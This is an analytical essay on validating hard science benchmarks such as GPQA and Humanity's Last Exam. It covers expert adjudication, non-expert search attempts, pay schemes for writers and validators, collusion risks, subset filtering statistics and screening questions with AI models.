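GPQA had no third specialist to settle disagreements between an expert and a question writer. If the two expert answers to each of the 546 questions followed the overall rates, about 380 answers differed from the key, and for about 290 of those the expert did not admit a mistake. The team could judge these only by the experts' comments.

In adjudication, another person settles disagreements between reviewers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, used it to check questions that a language model had generated about figures in scientific papers. Four of their six experts specialized in biology, chemistry, computer science or physics, and the other two were senior reviewers with broader experience. One specialist and one senior reviewer checked each question, and the senior reviewer decided whether to accept it without seeing the specialist's decision. If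 they disagreed, the other senior reviewer decided.

The experts reviewed 260 questions in this way and rejected 25. Of the 235 they kept, they accepted 145 without changes and made minor revisions to 69 and major revisions to 21. Only 24 questions needed adjudication. Among the kept questions, the first two reviewers agreed 91% of the time on whether the question needed revision and 96% on whether its final answer did.

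These agreement rates are much higher than GPQA's 74%, but they measure something different. Li and colleagues' reviewers worked independently of each other, but they inspected the reference answer along with the question, so a convincing error could have misled both. Disagreements also went to a generalist adjudicator, who might have had to decide a point of physics between a physicist and another generalist. *MuseBench* avoids the first problem because its experts answered without seeing the answer key, and the third expert came in only afterwards.

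If GPQA had used this procedure, a third specialist would have had to look at up to 290 answers. At 15 minutes each, this would have added at most about 70 hours to the 270 hours spent on the two rounds of expert checks. Finding a third specialist for each narrow area might have been harder than paying for the time.

A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions from HLE gives an idea of how many disputes would turn out to be the expert's mistake. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question and let the question writers reply to criticism. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer.

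Letting the author reply also carries a risk, because the author wants the question to survive and knows the topic better than most reviewers. When Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired HLE questions for *HLE-Verified*, they kept the original authors out of the decision. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to each faulty question, and other experts chose between the proposals or combined them. The final version had to test what the author had intended, with as few changes as possible. The experts could also leave a question undecided, and they marked 689 of HLE's 2,500 questions as uncertain, in some cases because specialists still disagreed about the answer.

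## The attempt by outsiders with web access

After the expert checks, three non-expert validators from other fields attempted each GPQA question with web access. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. GPQA attributes this to large bonuses for correct answers and the validators' own interest in the problems.

A low score from outsiders is little evidence that a question set is Google-proof unless they tried to answer correctly. Someone with nothing to gain could pick an option after a minute, and any set would look Google-proof if only bored people had attempted it. But three serious 35-minute attempts at each of 546 questions take more than 950 hours, over three times as long as the experts spent checking.

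Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the web access as unrestricted, so it is unclear whether validators could also use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Using one would have made little difference in 2023, because a validator who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored only about five points more than the outsiders did.

### How much the outsiders knew

The outsiders scored 34%, against 25% for blind guessing. Over roughly 1,640 attempts, luck alone would almost never produce that gap, so they must have known or found something. If they guessed at random on every other question, they knew or found about 12% of the answers.

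Outsiders can sometimes rule out an option because it has the wrong units or is absurdly large. If they eliminated one distractor on every question and guessed among the other three options, they would score 33% on average instead of 25%, without solving any of the questions.

Good distractors have the opposite effect. Suppose three chemists attempt the invented DNA question, whose answer is three pieces. One looks up the sequence that TaqI cuts, finds it once in the question and answers "two". Another reads that bisulfite turns C into T, concludes that TaqI has nowhere left to cut and answers "one". The third finds a laboratory protocol, works through the treated strand and answers "three". The first two chemists' research led them to wrong answers, while a blind guess would have given each a one-in-four chance of being right.

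The table shows how many answers the outsiders would have to know to score 34%, depending on how often they pick the right option when they don't know the answer.

| Chance of picking the right option without knowing it | Share of answers known |
|---|---|
| 15% | 22% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 33% | 1% |

The outsiders may therefore have known anywhere from almost none of the answers to a fifth of them, and the score alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

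An average of 12% could also describe two different kinds of question set. If every outsider could find the answers to the same 12% of questions and guessed at the rest, all three outsiders would be right on about 73 of the 546 questions. They would all be right on only about 21 if every attempt at every question had the same 34% chance of success. In the first case, the set contains a block of searchable questions that can be found and removed, and GPQA did use the three attempts to select its harder subsets.

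GPQA also did not test outsiders without web access, so it is unclear how much of their 34% accuracy came from searching. Some validators will have remembered an answer from an undergraduate course or a neighbouring field.

### What a failed search leaves open

The outsiders' score shows that these people mostly could not find the answers in about half an hour with the search tools of 2023. Other people might have done better. People with a PhD in another field are a more demanding test than the general public, but their relevant knowledge varies widely. A biochemist attempting an organic chemistry question knows much more of the relevant material than an astronomer does.

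It is less clear that more time would have helped. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They collected each person's best guess at regular intervals, and scores stayed largely flat among participants who had only ordinary web search. These participants knew less science than GPQA's outsiders, who might have made better use of the extra hours, but the result suggests that people without the background tend to stop making progress early.

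A failed search also doesn't show that the answer is missing from the web. In the DNA example, all three chemists had access to a protocol that explains the whole problem, but two of them never looked for it because they thought they had already answered the question. Other searchers fail because they don't know the technical term that would lead them to the right page.

### Retrieval or reasoning

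AI companies often present GPQA as a test of reasoning. An article on the website From the New World calls this a misrepresentation and singles out Anthropic. GPQA's makers set out to write questions that clever generalists could not solve, so the article argues that the set must measure the "highly specific domain expertise" those generalists lack. The article accepts GPQA as a useful measure of information retrieval beyond what search engines can do, but objects to the claim that a high score shows superhuman reasoning.

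The label is still in use. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its representative example of a reasoning benchmark.

The critic is right that the outsiders' low score is poor evidence that the questions need unusual reasoning ability. People with PhDs in other sciences are good at reasoning, and these outsiders could look up facts on the web, but they would also have failed questions that depended on an obscure fact. A hypothetical question might ask in which of four valleys a 1950s survey found a certain lichen. Anyone who had read the survey could answer immediately, but almost nobody else could.

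But GPQA's expert validators would probably have failed that question too, since they had to answer without seeing the answer key. A question that depends on a fact only its writer knows does not pass a check by two other specialists. The check therefore pushes writers towards knowledge that is common within a field, which leaves reasoning as one of the main ways to make a question hard.

The experts' mistakes also suggest that they were working answers out, since people make careless slips like the one on the quantum computing question when they calculate. Similarly, a chemist with a doctorate, commenting on From the New World, suspected that most organic chemists would have to write out all the possible mirror-image pairs to answer one of the chemistry questions, and might still get it wrong.

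Some evidence from AI models supports the critic. In tests by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on GPQA with little or no written reasoning before answering. A model with enough knowledge seems to need few written steps for most of the questions, although it may do some steps without writing them down.

A more direct test would be to give outsiders a sheet with all the facts a question depends on. For the DNA question, the sheet would include the sequence TaqI cuts and the fact that bisulfite treatment followed by PCR turns every C without a methyl group into a T. Most chemists could probably then work out the answer. This would show that they had lacked knowledge, but part of what they lacked was a sense of which facts mattered, which no single web page supplies. Whether that sense counts as retrieval or reasoning is largely a matter of definition. If outsiders still failed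 with the sheet, the case that the question tests reasoning would be much stronger.

If an outsider only lacks a fact, an AI assistant can cite a source for the outsider to check. But a citation helps little if the outsider can't follow the argument, so questions that require following one are a harder test of any method for supervising AI.

The critic's argument applies more strongly to HLE than to GPQA. Phan and colleagues accepted questions on highly specific topics, including trivia and local customs. They also included questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge beyond what is readily available online. Such questions are hard to answer by searching because the answer may not be online. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes them difficult for outside reviewers to verify.

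### Using a search model in place of people

HLE's reviewers had to score a question 0 if its answer was on the web, but their reviews were short and left little time to search. Putting all 2,500 questions through GPQA's procedure would have taken 7,500 attempts and nearly 4,400 hours.

Phan and colleagues used AI models instead. They flagged questions as potentially searchable if a model answered them correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. People then checked each flagged question and removed it if they could easily find the answer with a web search. The models were search versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the Sonar models from the search company Perplexity. Scale Labs, which publishes HLE's leaderboard, announced the removals in April 2025.

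This design has an advantage over GPQA's because each model attempts the question both with and without search, which shows how much search adds to what the model can answer without it. A human version would need two groups of outsiders, one of them without web access.

Luck can still produce the same pattern. About a quarter of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. A model that guessed blindly among five options on both attempts would be wrong without search and right with it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Across 600 such questions, that would be 96 false alarms from a single model, so the manual check was essential. The questions were also public by then, so a search could have found a copy of HLE itself.

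A search model can also fail to flag questions whose answers are online. It may stop after a few pages, misread a diagram or fail to open a scanned book, and nobody will check the question by hand afterwards. The manual check also removed only questions whose answers were easy to find, so a question that takes a determined person twenty minutes of searching could pass HLE's test but fail GPQA's.

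Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same on HLE before and after the removals. These similar scores are little evidence of how many questions were searchable, because the procedure selects questions that a model gets wrong without search. If a model without search scores 10% on 2,600 questions and the makers remove 100 that it got wrong, its score rises only to 10.4%.

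People and search models are likely to expose different flaws in a question. A search model can try many phrasings quickly and will find an answer buried in a long document. A person is more likely to solve a question by an unexpected route, for example by recognising a familiar problem from another field or seeing that only one option has the right units. People also leave a better record of why they failed, which a writer can use to improve the distractors.

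It makes sense to run the search models first, since they are cheap, and pay people to attempt only the questions that remain. The makers can also repeat the automated check whenever better search models appear. GPQA's result for outsiders dates from 2023, and updating it would mean paying for another 950 hours of their time.

### When outsiders can ask an AI

The most informative experiment so far on outsiders with AI help, by Zhang and colleagues, used eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science worked on the shorter questions over two months, alternating between ordinary web search and AI models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people with a background in science or engineering did the longer programming tasks, each with or without AI.

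AI access raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% with web search and 27.7% with AI. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the web but not AI scored 22.2%. The virology scores are not comparable with GPQA's 34% because many of the virology questions ask for every correct statement in a list, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

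The novices often did worse than the AI would have done without them. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3% with AI help, below the experts' 32.5% and the best model's 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, they scored 42.2% and the best model scored 60.5%. They would have scored higher on both by copying the best model's answers, but they had no way of knowing which model was best.

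The exception was HLE, where novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model may be especially useful on questions of this kind. But a few participants found HLE questions posted in full online, which led the team to stop collecting HLE data early. Only ten people answered the short questions, so a few leaked answers could account for much of the difference.

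*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports the other recent experiment, which examined more closely what people do with an AI's suggestions. Participants recruited online answered the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Some saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions set aside for testing, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%.

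Most of the improvement came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Only about 30 of the 191 questions came from GPQA and HLE. The rest tested other skills, such as reading long texts and spotting deception, so the result may not apply to graduate science. It fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

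GPQA is no longer Google-proof for anyone who can use a current model. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026. An outsider could paste the Diamond questions into the top-scoring model, copy its answers and get about the same score without understanding any of them.

"Unrestricted web search" meant a clear set of tools in 2023, but anyone who repeats GPQA's test today has to decide whether to allow AI, because even an ordinary Google search can return an AI-written answer. To keep AI out of the web-only condition, Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI Overviews.

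If outsiders are banned from using AI, their results stay comparable with GPQA's and still show how much a question depends on expertise. But the ban is hard to enforce. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere. They were somewhat reassured because most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no reward for correct answers. Large bonuses like GPQA's would make people try harder but would also give them a reason to cheat.

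If the makers let outsiders use AI, the outsiders' score mostly measures the AI. The test then becomes an expensive way to screen questions against a model, and hardly any of the Diamond questions would pass it.

Testing whether outsiders can tell a right answer from a wrong one would be more useful for oversight research. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with AI and 35% without it. A set's makers could show outsiders an AI's answer that is correct half the time and let them investigate it with any tools except another AI. The makers would keep the questions on which outsiders' verdicts were little better than chance. Current models make too few mistakes on GPQA to supply enough wrong answers, so the makers would have to instruct a model to argue for one of the distractors,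 as in Michael and colleagues' debates.

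## Payments that reward difficulty

A project that pays writers a flat fee per question will mostly get easy questions, because they are the quickest to write. If it pays only for difficulty, it will get flawed questions, because a vague question or a wrong answer key makes people fail without any extra work from the writer. The writer's pay therefore has to depend on how both experts and outsiders do on the question.

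### A formula for the writer's pay

The simplest scheme adds two kinds of bonus to a base fee:

writer's pay = base + (expert bonus × number of experts who match the key) + (outsider bonus × number of outsiders who fail)

In an invented example, the base is $10, and the writer gets $20 for each of two experts who matches the key and $10 for each of three outsiders who fails. Suppose that each expert has an 80% chance of answering a hard, sound question correctly, and each outsider a 30% chance. On average, the question earns

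$10 + (2 × 0.8 × $20) + (3 × 0.7 × $10) = $63.

The table compares it with an easy question and a flawed one, and shows what happens if the project drops either bonus.

| Question | Experts right | Outsiders right | Full formula | No expert bonus | No outsider bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | $54 | $16 | $48 |
| Hard and sound | 80% | 30% | $63 | $31 | $42 |
| Flawed | 30% | 25% | $44.50 | $32.50 | $22 |

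Without the expert bonus, the flawed question pays best. Few writers would write one deliberately, but a careless writer would have no financial reason to look for the flaw.

The full formula ranks the three questions correctly, but the hard question earns only 17% more than the easy one. A writer therefore earns more per hour by writing easy questions unless the hard ones take less than 17% longer. The formula also pays for questions that meet only half the requirements. A question that everybody answers correctly earns $50 and one that nobody answers correctly earns $40, although neither is useful.

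A stricter scheme pays a single bonus only for questions that pass both tests. Suppose the writer gets the $10 base plus $100 if both experts match the key and at least two of the three outsiders fail. If the validators' answers are independent, the writer earns the bonus about 50% of the time for the hard question, 9% for the easy one and 8% for the flawed one. The writer then averages $60, $19 and $18 per question, so the hard question pays more per hour even if it takes three times as long to write as the easy one.

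The drawback is that half of the good, hard questions would earn only $10, often because an expert made a mistake. Specialists who already have good jobs may not tolerate that for long.

QuALITY offered writers a small bonus with strict conditions. Pang and colleagues paid $12.50 for ten questions on a passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met the conditions. Most validators had to choose the writer's answer and rate the question unambiguous, and most hurried readers had to get it wrong. Writers earned an average of 4.2 bonuses per passage, so the base made up about 70% of their pay. Their total pay came to roughly $21 an hour. They also received detailed feedback after each round. Without feedback, writers can't learn much from a missed bonus because they don't know why the question failed to earn it.

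### What happens when writers try to beat a model

An experiment with crowdworkers gives some idea of how much accuracy suffers when pay depends on difficulty. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned writers to two groups, both of which wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group earned $2 per question. In the other, an AI model answered each question immediately, and the writer earned an extra $1 if the model got it wrong. Each group wrote 2,170 questions.

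The second group's questions were much harder for AI. People outscored eight other models by 18.3 points on them, compared with 7.5 points on the first group's questions. But validators agreed with the answer key less often. Five validators answered each question, and the team used two of the five answers, picked at random, to check the key and the other three to measure human performance. At least one of the two matched the key on 88.7% of the second group's questions, compared with 92.0% of the first group's. Both matched it on 62.7% of the second group's questions and 68.7% of the first group's.

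These losses are modest, and some will reflect hard questions rather than flawed ones. The second group also saw the model's answers and could try again, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra dollar from that of the feedback. Reading-comprehension questions may also understate the problem for graduate science, where the validator doesn't have a passage that contains the answer.

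Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, had 12 teams write trivia questions that people could answer but AI systems could not. No human team or AI system correctly answered 73 of the 184 questions used in the competition. Some of these were just hard, but writers had also used tricks that made questions ambiguous or subjective. One question, for example, depended on which video game characters count as the "most popular and well-known". Of the questions written by experienced trivia writers, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those written by college students.

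Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, later tried to fix this with a score called AdvScore, which they used to award writers prizes of $500, $250 and $100. For each question, a statistical model estimates the chance that skilled people answer correctly and the chance that skilled AI systems do. The difference between the two is the margin, and the score is

margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability).

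Disagreement measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of getting the question right, and discriminability measures how well the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. A question that both people and machines get wrong has a margin near zero, so writers earn almost nothing for trick questions.

The score depends mostly on the margin, because average disagreement on the four scored datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, which lowers a score by 10% at most. A project like GPQA could replace the AI systems with outsiders, and the three questions in the invented example would then have margins of 15, 50 and 5 points. However, GPQA collected only about five answers per question, too few to estimate a single question's margin or disagreement reliably.

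### Paying experts to solve the question

An expert validator paid a flat fee can guess after a minute and move on. If the expert's time is worth $100 an hour, spending 15 minutes on a question instead of one minute costs about $23. On the hard, sound question above, the extra work raises the chance of matching the answer key from 25% to 80%, so a bonus for matching would have to be at least $42 to make the extra work worthwhile for the money alone.

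Such a bonus also rewards experts for guessing what the writer believes, even if they suspect that the writer is wrong. Experts who lose the bonus have a motive to blame the question instead of admitting a mistake. Discounting admitted mistakes raised GPQA's agreement rate from 65% to 74%, so the way a project pays its experts can change the agreement rate it reports.

Sugawara's team kept validators' pay from depending on disputed answer keys by mixing in questions whose answers the team already knew, about one in ten. Validators earned a bonus if they got at least 80% of these right and lost access to the work if they got less than 60%.

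Pang and colleagues instead paid validators who had read the whole passage $0.50 for each question on which they agreed with the majority about both the answer and whether the question was clear. In the first round, validators had only needed to agree on the answer. A majority rule needs more validators than GPQA's two experts. It also penalises a validator who is the only one to spot an ambiguity, although that may be the most useful response the project gets.

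None of these bonuses rewards helpful comments. A project could reward the first expert's comments by paying that expert extra if the second expert's answer to the revised question matches the key. The first expert would then gain by finding faults early and suggesting clear wording. This wouldn't work for the second expert's comments, because no other expert answers the question afterwards.

### Paying outsiders to succeed

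Because the writer earns more when outsiders get a question wrong, the outsiders must be paid more for correct answers. Otherwise nobody has a reason to show that an answer is easy to look up.

A bonus for correct answers gives outsiders the least incentive on the hard questions a project is trying to collect. GPQA's outsiders scored only nine percentage points above guessing after 35 minutes. If their time was also worth $100 an hour, the 34 minutes they could have saved by guessing were worth about $57, and the bonus would have had to be about $630 per correct answer to repay them on average. Outsiders don't know their odds in advance, and someone who expected to get 60% right would need only about $160. But people who learn how badly they are doing will probably lower their expectations, so a project has a reason to hold back the results until the end. The calculation also suggests that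 the outsiders' own interest in the problems mattered a lot.

Catch questions, which anyone who tries should get right, are a cheaper way to check effort. Pang and colleagues put one in every set of ten for their hurried readers, such as asking who spoke a line that a keyword search would find at once. The readers earned $2.25 per set plus $0.20 per correct answer. They got 83.8% of the catch questions right and 48.2% of the writers' questions, so lack of effort does not explain most of their failures. A graduate science set could do the same with questions that a non-specialist can answer after twenty minutes of careful searching.

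The hurried readers also improved with practice. Their accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. Writers whose bonuses depend on outsiders' failures would then earn less for questions of the same quality.

### Collusion and AI use

A writer could offer to split the bonus with an outsider who fails on purpose. In the invented example, the writer gains $10 from each failure, so the two would lose money overall if a correct answer paid the outsider more than $10.

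Collusion between writers and experts is harder to prevent, because both gain when the expert's answer matches the key. If the writer of the flawed question tells both experts the answer, the question's average earnings rise from $44.50 to $72.50, more than a hard question written honestly would earn. Under the all-or-nothing bonus, they rise from $18 to $94. Changing the payment amounts doesn't remove the incentive to collude, so the organisers have to keep writers and experts from identifying each other.

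QuALITY could easily keep its writers and validators separate because it hired writers on the freelancing site Upwork and validators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. This is harder in a narrow scientific field, where the only two available specialists may be old colleagues. GPQA's specialists also answered each other's questions, which could make them lenient towards someone who might check their work next. Experts who answer before seeing the key can't fake a match, but if their answer is different, they can generously blame their own mistake instead of the question.

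AI makes it easier to earn a bonus without doing the work. Sung and colleagues knew that writers in their contest used ChatGPT, and warned that the resulting questions could satisfy a scoring formula and still be vague or confusing. An outsider could now get the answer from a model in a minute and collect the reward for success. It would be worse if an expert did this, because the writer may have used the same model to work out the answer key. Both would then repeat the model's mistakes, and those shared mistakes would raise the agreement rate.

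Supervised sessions would let a project keep the bonus, but they would raise costs and rule out specialists who can only work from home.

### What GPQA cost

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary, and participants earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget allows two hours of paid time per question: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of two experts and 20 for each of three outsiders. For 546 questions, that gives

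546 × 2 hours × $100 = $109,200,

which is within 10% of the reported total.

The figures fit less well with the time outsiders actually spent. At 35 minutes per attempt, each question took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the whole set took about 1,500 hours. At that total, $120,000 works out at $80 an hour. This may be because the outsiders' pay depended on the number of questions and correct answers, in which case their extra time cost the project nothing.

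The outsiders account for half of the budgeted time and almost two-thirds of the actual time. Writing takes up only a quarter of the budget. Someone who wanted a cheaper set would therefore be tempted to drop the outsiders first, but this would also remove the direct evidence that the questions are Google-proof.

The total comes to $220 per question collected, or $606 for each of the 198 in the Diamond set. QuALITY's questions cost $9.10 each, including those that failed validation, but its validators only had to read carefully.

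### HLE's prizes and co-authorship

Humanity's Last Exam paid its question writers through a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed earlier. A question was eligible for either reward only if several leading AI models had first failed to answer it correctly.

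The prize pool amounts to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in HLE's final set, close to what GPQA spent per question. But GPQA also paid for checking, while HLE's prizes went only to writers, and half of the pool went to 50 questions. If all 13,000 submissions that passed the model screening had had an equal chance at the 550 prizes, each would have had about a 4% chance of winning and earned $38 on average, compared with about $50 for half an hour of a GPQA writer's work.

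Co-authorship may therefore have been the bigger attraction for many contributors, and it cost the organisers nothing. The paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* with the contributors listed as a consortium (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026). It reports that prizes and authorship together drew in qualified experts, particularly people with advanced degrees or notable technical experience.

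HLE paid no base fee and no bonus when an independent expert reached the same answer. Its reviewers and organisers judged quality, but the reviewers saw the proposed answer and had only a few minutes per question, so a question with a wrong answer and a convincing explanation could win a prize.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, argued that this incentive led to trick questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, in its own audit, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading.

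The submission process made it easy to adjust a question until the models failed. A contributor who posts as sweenesm describes typing a question and its options into a form and seeing whether each model answered correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. They encouraged writers to change details such as the number of options if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to reduce lucky guesses, but repeated rewording may also produce a question that models fail because it has become unclear.

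Sweenesm submitted two questions on materials science. For one, sweenesm picked a topic on which the literature had contained false ideas that researchers later corrected, hoping that models would repeat the old mistakes. This can make a good question, since a specialist should know about the correction, but a writer or reviewer who missed it would defend the wrong answer. The question didn't make it into HLE, and sweenesm doesn't know why.

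The organisers' call for questions told writers to "avoid trick questions" and required answers that other experts would accept. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that stumping the models doesn't by itself make a question good. But writers could see immediately whether they had stumped the models, while they might never learn whether another specialist would have reached their answer.

In the *Nature* paper, the organisers defend their design partly by saying that outside reviewers misunderstood some questions. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, but the reviewers looked for published support for the answer as a standalone claim. This is a fair point if the wording of those questions makes the task clear. It can't explain errors in the exact-answer questions, which make up about three-quarters of HLE, or address what the prizes encouraged.

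The incentive probably did some harm, as FutureHouse argues, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of HLE's errors. In the experiment by Sugawara and colleagues, rewarding writers for fooling a model lowered the share of valid questions by only 3.3 points, far less than any published error rate for HLE. The effect may have been larger for HLE, where the prizes were much larger than a dollar and the subjects much harder. But even honest writers make mistakes, and a wrong answer key makes a question more likely to stump the models, whether or not the writer intended a trick. A thorough check by a second specialist would have caught many errors of both kinds.

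After the release, Scale AI announced a bug bounty that ran until March 21, 2025 and offered rewards for reports of major errors but not minor typos. Under the contest rules, the organisers were to notify prize winners before the paper came out, so the prizes could not depend on errors reported through the bounty.

The organisers could have made the prizes depend on expert agreement, and checking it would have cost a fraction of the prize pool. Getting two blind expert answers to each of the 550 winning questions would have taken 275 hours at GPQA's pace, or about $27,500 at its rates. If each answer had taken an hour, the cost would have been $110,000. Some winning questions would have failed the check, and their replacements would have needed checking too. The rule would also have excluded many of the questions based on contributors' own experiments.

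## Filtering into harder subsets

Even well-paid writers produce some easy or flawed questions, so a question set usually includes only some of the questions collected for it. GPQA chose questions by how people had answered them, whereas Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SuperGPQA relied heavily on AI models.

### GPQA's three sets

The extended set is unfiltered. Later papers often give GPQA's size as 448, the number of questions in the main set, but they don't explain how the team chose those questions.

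For a question to enter the 198-question Diamond set, both expert validators had to match the answer key, or one had to match it while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake, as Rein explains in his NYU post. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, most of the three non-expert validators also had to answer incorrectly, so at most one could be right.

The expert test for GPQA Diamond removes hard questions as well as flawed ones. Suppose that when experts miss a sound question, they made a demonstrable mistake a quarter of the time. A question that 95% of experts can answer would then pass the test 93% of the time, while one that 60% can answer would pass only 48% of the time. Diamond therefore favours questions that are easy for experts and hard for outsiders. This suits oversight research, but it doesn't make Diamond the hardest possible test for an AI model, even though people often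 call it the hardest part of GPQA.

The expert test probably removed more questions than the outsider test. If all answers were independent and followed the overall rates for the extended set, 54% of questions would pass the expert test and 73% would pass the outsider test. About 39% would pass both, or 214 of the set's 546 questions, close to the actual 198.

### What three attempts can tell

Three attempts say little about any single question. If outsiders have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at most one of three succeeds is

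0.4³ + (3 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.35.

A question that most outsiders can answer would therefore pass the outsider test about a third of the time. The table compares this test with a stricter one that uses nine outsiders and allows at most three successes.

| Outsiders' true chance of success | Passes with three attempts | Passes with nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 83% |
| 34% | 73% | 63% |
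| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 35% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.3% |

Both tests keep about the same share of the questions on which outsiders can only guess, but nine attempts remove far more of the easier ones. Nine attempts at every question would have taken almost 2,900 hours instead of about 950. Adding six attempts only for the 198 questions that had already passed both tests would be quicker, at about 700 hours.

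Three attempts are more useful for improving a whole set than for judging one question. Suppose outsiders have a 70% chance of answering correctly on a fifth of the questions, because the answers are fairly easy to find, and a 25% chance on the rest. They would score 34% overall, as GPQA's outsiders did. The outsider test would reduce the share of easy questions from 20% to 6%, and the outsiders' true accuracy from 34% to 28%.

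### Why a filtered set needs new participants

In that example, the outsiders' recorded score on the remaining questions would be 17%, although their true accuracy is 28%. The recorded score is lower because the test removes questions that two or three outsiders answered correctly, even if by luck, and keeps those on which they were unlucky.

The effect is easiest to see when filtering achieves nothing. Suppose that every question is equally hard and outsiders have a 34% chance on each. The questions with at most one success are then no harder than the others, but the recorded score on them is

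(3 × 0.34 × 0.66²) ÷ (3 × 0.73) = 0.20,

or 20%. This is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, even though these outsiders do better than that. Even outsiders who could answer half of all questions would appear to score only 25%.

Selection raises the experts' score in the same way. Suppose experts have a 65% chance of matching the key on every question, and a quarter of their mismatches are demonstrable mistakes. Their recorded score on the questions that pass the expert test would be 89%. Correcting for demonstrable mistakes would raise it to 100%, because questions with any other kind of mismatch are excluded. The recorded gap between experts and outsiders would be 69 points, more than twice the true gap of 31.

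A fair human score for a subset has to come from new participants, because the original participants' answers, and therefore their luck, determined which questions stayed in it.

In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts to compare with its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that they had PhDs and answered the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

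This is much closer to the 65% that GPQA's experts scored on the extended set than to the 89% that selection alone could produce. The difference from 65% could be due to chance, because the margin of error on 198 questions is about six points in either direction if each question received one answer.

The score is surprisingly low if the expert test removed most of the flawed questions. If experts match the key on 85% of sound questions and 25% of flawed ones, as in the earlier calculation, new experts would score about 83% on a set with 3% flawed questions. They would score 70% only if 25% of the questions were flawed, the share assumed before any filtering.

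The expert test very likely removed at least some flawed questions. OpenAI's experts may have scored lower than expected because they were working further from their own specialities, or had less time or less reason to try hard. GPQA's experts may also have found sound questions harder than the calculation assumes. In any case, 70% is a better estimate of a newly recruited specialist's score on Diamond than any estimate based on the original validators' answers.

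### Screening questions with AI models

HLE's contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that AI models couldn't answer. Models could screen these attempts cheaply, whereas having three outsiders spend 35 minutes on each one would have taken over 120,000 hours and cost about $12 million at GPQA's rates.

About 13,000 submissions, or 19% of attempts, were too hard for the models. Writers could change a question and try again, so this percentage isn't the share of distinct questions that were hard enough. Review and revision reduced the submissions to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers approved the 2,500 public questions and a separate private set.

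The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For questions without images, the organisers added OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that asked for an exact answer could pass only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that answer might have been correct by chance.

Without this allowance, lucky guesses would have removed most of the multiple-choice questions that none of the models understood. If six models guess independently among five options, all six are wrong only 26% of the time, but at least five are wrong 66% of the time. Exact-answer questions don't need the allowance because a lucky guess is much less likely.

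The allowance makes less difference when there are more options. If six models guessed among ten options, at least five would be wrong 89% of the time. A writer could therefore improve a question's chances of passing the filter by adding distractors, without making the science harder.

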